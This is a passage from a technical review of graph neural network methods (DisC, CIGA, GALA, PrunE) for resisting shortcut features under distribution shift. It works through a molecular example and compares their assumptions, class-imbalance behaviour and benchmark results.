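At a bias degree of 0.95, LDD accounts for 33 of DisC's 50 points of improvement. The remaining 17 points probably come mostly from the edge mask. The GCN with DisC scored 65.5% on backgrounds with new colours, about the same as on familiar ones, which is good evidence that it no longer relied much on background colour. The plain GCN is also a weak baseline, since DiffPool, a different architecture, scored 34 points higher without any special training.

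The gain was smaller on the clothing graphs, where accuracy at a bias degree of 0.95 rose from 47.7% to 63.9%, and on the hiragana characters, where it rose from 20.7% to 36.6%. GPro, a later method that separates the parts in several stages, also uses generalised cross-entropy. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs via Progressive Inference* (2025) reports average improvements of 13.91%, 17.75% and 21.29% over ordinary designs at bias degrees of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95.

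DisC's mask has an advantage as an explanation because each edge's score depends only on the two nodes it connects, so the score cannot encode information about the rest of the graph. When Fan and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring edges and trained new networks on the result, those networks also improved. But scoring edges this way is a disadvantage for molecules, because if the features record only the element, every carbon–carbon bond gets the same score, whether it belongs to M or to R.

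More complex masks also need to be interpreted with caution. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) compared networks that produce their own explanations with an uninformed baseline, and concluded that one can't assume such explanations are faithful by design. Faithfulness varied greatly between datasets. So the few pictures in which CAL's and DisC's masks highlight a planted motif are limited evidence about what those networks use.

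### How DisC's weights behave when one class is scarce

Fan and colleagues' datasets have roughly equal classes. When classes are unequal, defaulting to the majority class is also easy to learn, so the bias network may learn it along with the shortcut. We can calculate the consequences for the running example if we assume that the bias network has finished training and uses only the ring, and that the causal network still gives every molecule a 50% probability.

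| | Chance of activity with R | Chance of activity without R |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 31% | 3% |
| DisC weights, bias network trained with ordinary cross-entropy | 45% | 38% |
| DisC weights, bias network trained with generalised cross-entropy | 81% | almost 100% |

With ordinary cross-entropy, the weights nearly remove the ring's association with activity. Generalised cross-entropy makes the bias network overconfident. For a group in which a fraction $\pi$ is active, the network's best prediction has odds of $(\pi/(1-\pi))^{1/(1-q)}$. At $q = 0.7$, it therefore predicts a 6% chance of activity for a group that is 31% active, and practically zero for one that is 3% active. The 720 inactive molecules without the ring then get almost no weight, so the ring's absence becomes a sign of activity.

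The calculation leaves out the exchanged vectors and describes only one moment in training, although the weights change as the causal network learns. It still shows that a method tuned on balanced classes can overcorrect when one class is scarce.

### Why one training distribution is not enough

The main objection to these methods, more basic than any fault in their losses, is that a single pooled training set can be consistent with two different deciding substructures. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*. They consider data from several environments, such as laboratories. The deciding substructure has the same relationship to the label in every environment, but the shortcut's relationship to the label varies.

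Suppose two laboratories each contribute the same number of molecules, half of them active. The labels are noisy, so no substructure predicts them perfectly. The table shows how often the motif and the ring predict the correct label in two hypothetical scenarios.

| | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, motif | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| World A, ring | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| World B, motif | 90% | 70% | 80% |
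| World B, ring | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The motif decides the label in world A, and the ring decides it in world B. If the two substructures indicate the wrong label independently of each other within each laboratory, both indicate the correct label in 64% of the pooled molecules in either world. Every other combination is also as common in world A as in world B, so the pooled datasets are the same. Any method that receives only pooled data must choose the same substructure in both worlds and will be wrong in one of them, however many molecules the data includes.

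Knowing which laboratory each molecule came from would resolve the ambiguity, because we could check which substructure is equally reliable in both laboratories. Dividing the data arbitrarily wouldn't help, because the shortcut would then be about equally reliable in each part.

Random pairing can also worsen a mistake about which part decides the label. Suppose the motif points to the correct label in 75% of training graphs and the shortcut in 85%. If a method mistakes the shortcut for the deciding part, each new example takes its shortcut and label from one graph and its motif from another. The shortcut's reliability stays at 85%, but the motif's falls to 50%. Chen and colleagues derive this result for methods that recombine estimated parts of graphs, and it also applies to the pairing in CAL.

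### CIGA and GALA

One reply is to assume more about the deciding substructure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, introduced CIGA, which assumes that the deciding feature varies no more within a class than the shortcut does:

$$H(C \mid Y) \le H(S \mid Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $Y$ is now the true label. CIGA extracts a subgraph $\hat G_c$ from each graph and trains a classifier on it. An additional loss makes the subgraphs from graphs with the same label similar to one another and different from those of other classes. In the running example, every active molecule has M but only 80% have R, so M should be the better match.

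The assumption can fail when a class contains several structural types. Suppose half of 500 active molecules contain M and the other half M′, while 500 inactive molecules contain neither. If a ring R occurs in 95% of the active and 5% of the inactive molecules, the deciding feature (M, M′ or neither) has an average entropy of 0.5 bits given the label, compared with 0.29 for the ring. CIGA would favour the ring because it is more uniform within each class, although M and M′ determine the label.

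CIGA's first version also requires knowing the size of the deciding substructure. The second version replaces this requirement by encouraging the remainder to also predict the label, though no better than the extracted part does. Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, object that this can move deciding information into the remainder. In the running example, the ring provides 0.10 bits of information about the label, all of which M also provides, and M provides another 0.36 bits. Halder and colleagues would therefore reward only the information that both parts share.

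On Spurious-Motif, CIGA's second version raised accuracy from 49.6% to 63.4% at a bias of 0.9, and from 59.5% to 77.3% at a bias of 0.33, where the base graph carries almost no information about the label. Since the larger gain came without a shortcut, CIGA probably helped with the much larger test graphs at least as much as with the correlation. On three drug datasets split by assay, scaffold or size, it raised AUC-ROC by only 0.9 to 1.4 points over ordinary training. Training on randomly shuffled data, which removes the shift, scored 12 to 18 points higher than CIGA.

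Chen, Bian and colleagues, who raised the objection, also proposed GALA, which is meant to work whichever substructure is the stronger predictor. GALA uses an assistant network, trained in the ordinary way, to divide the graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it does not. It then makes the subgraphs extracted from same-label graphs similar across the two groups. If the assistant uses the ring, it classifies active molecules with the ring correctly and those without it incorrectly, so M is what the active molecules in the two groups have in common.

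The next table gives accuracy on three-class motif graphs. In each heading, the first number is how strongly the deciding substructure correlates with the label, and the second is how strongly the shortcut does. "Split only" is a network that extracts a subgraph but has no additional loss to help it find the right one. The last row shows the accuracy ordinary training could achieve without the shift.

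| | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| Split only | 83.8% | 83.1% | 53.4% | 38.3% |
| CAL | 77.0% | 63.0% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| DisC | 60.5% | 54.3% | 45.1% | 39.4% |
| CIGA | 84.0% | 83.2% | 57.9% | 43.6% |
| GALA | 84.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| No shift | 84.7% | 85.4% | 84.3% | 78.4% |

When the deciding substructure is the stronger predictor, CIGA performs almost the same as the network that only extracts a subgraph. When the shortcut is stronger, CIGA's assumption fails and its accuracy falls sharply, while GALA stays above 70%. DisC does worse than ordinary training in the last two columns, even though they have the strong shortcut that its bias network needs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to DisC destroying too much of the learned information.

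GALA's theory adds two assumptions. Every shortcut must vary in reliability between training environments, and the same substructure must be the stronger predictor in all of them. (The printed formula for the second assumption excludes only equal strength within an environment, which would still permit the laboratory example. The accompanying explanation requires a consistent order.)

Even these assumptions do not fully resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the motif is 80% reliable in both laboratories, while the ring is 88% reliable in one and 82% in the other. The pooled data would be identical if the ring were instead 85% reliable in both, and the motif 82% in one and 78% in the other. The ring is the stronger predictor in both laboratories in either case, but the motif decides the label in the first case and the ring in the second. GALA's theorem avoids this problem by also assuming that the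 assistant's division separates the variations in the shortcut, which cannot be checked from the pooled data. A validation set from a different environment could help, but it would supply the additional information that is necessary according to the objection.

Class imbalance also creates a practical problem for the assistant. In the running example, a network that has learned only R labels all 1,000 molecules inactive, so GALA has no correctly classified active molecules to compare with the misclassified ones. Chen and colleagues suggest repeating the smaller set when the division is uneven, but this doesn't help when that set is empty. Class weights for the assistant would restore the division into 80 molecules with the ring and 20 without it.

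On six drug datasets, GALA improved on ordinary training by 0.8 to 3.8 points. Its gain on coloured digits was much larger, from 21.6% to 68.9%. DisC also did well on the digits, with 50.3%, but fell below ordinary training on all six drug datasets, so success with a planted colour does not reliably predict success with molecules.

*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) works without environment labels. It explicitly assumes that a fixed rule links the deciding substructure to the label, that environments differ only in the rest of the graph, and that every deciding substructure in the test data also appears in training. The last assumption matters for scarce structural types, because separating M from R does not teach the network to recognise M′ if M′ never occurs in the training set.

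### Pruning the edges that matter least

PrunE, the method of Yao and colleagues, tries to remove irrelevant edges instead of identifying the deciding ones directly. They found that existing methods often gave low scores to some edges of the deciding substructure and so kept only part of it. PrunE scores every edge and minimises

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1\left(\frac{\text{edges kept}}{\text{all edges}} - \eta\right)^2 + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{|E_s|}\sum_{e\in E_s}|p_e-\epsilon|.$$

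The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the pruned graph. The second sets a budget, with $\eta$ usually 0.5, 0.75 or 0.85. In the third, $E_s$ contains the lowest-scoring edges, and training pushes the probability of keeping each one, $p_e$, towards a value $\epsilon$ close to zero. The classification loss counteracts this pruning for edges that help predict the label.

With a budget of 0.75, PrunE aims to remove about seven or eight bonds from a molecule with 30. It can choose bonds outside both M and R, so the motif survives intact, but the ring may too. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some irrelevant edges strongly correlated with the label remain. PrunE therefore does not overcome the identifiability objection, but it damages the deciding substructure less. A scarce motif such as M′ may still be at risk, because its edges have low scores until the network has learned to use them.

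The table compares PrunE with the other methods. The first two columns give accuracy on motif graphs, and the last two give AUC-ROC on molecules, in percent. A dash means Yao and colleagues report no result. AIA creates altered training graphs designed to be difficult but keep the estimated deciding part.

| | Motifs, new base | Motifs, changed correlation | HIV, new scaffolds | EC50, new assays |
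|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7 | 81.4 | 69.6 | 64.9 |
| CAL | 65.6 | – | 67.4 | 74.9 |
| DisC | 51.1 | – | 68.1 | 61.9 |
| CIGA | 68.7 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 74.9 |
| AIA | 72.9 | 82.5 | 71.2 | 76.0 |
| PrunE | 91.5 | 90.3 | 71.8 | 78.0 |

The second column tests for a shortcut more directly. PrunE gained 9 points there, while CIGA and AIA gained about 1 point or less. On HIV molecules where the correlation between size and label had changed, PrunE raised AUC-ROC from 63.3% to 79.5%, compared with 74.2% for AIA. The large gain in the first column is on unfamiliar bases. Niv and Rabin's transformers reached about 92% on such a test with ordinary training and an additional structural input.

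The gains on molecules depend heavily on the baseline. On the EC50 data, which concern the potency of drug candidates, PrunE scored 78.0%, 13 points above Yao and colleagues' result for ordinary training. But Chen, Bian and colleagues reported 76.4% for ordinary training on the EC50 assay split, which would reduce PrunE's lead to less than 2 points.
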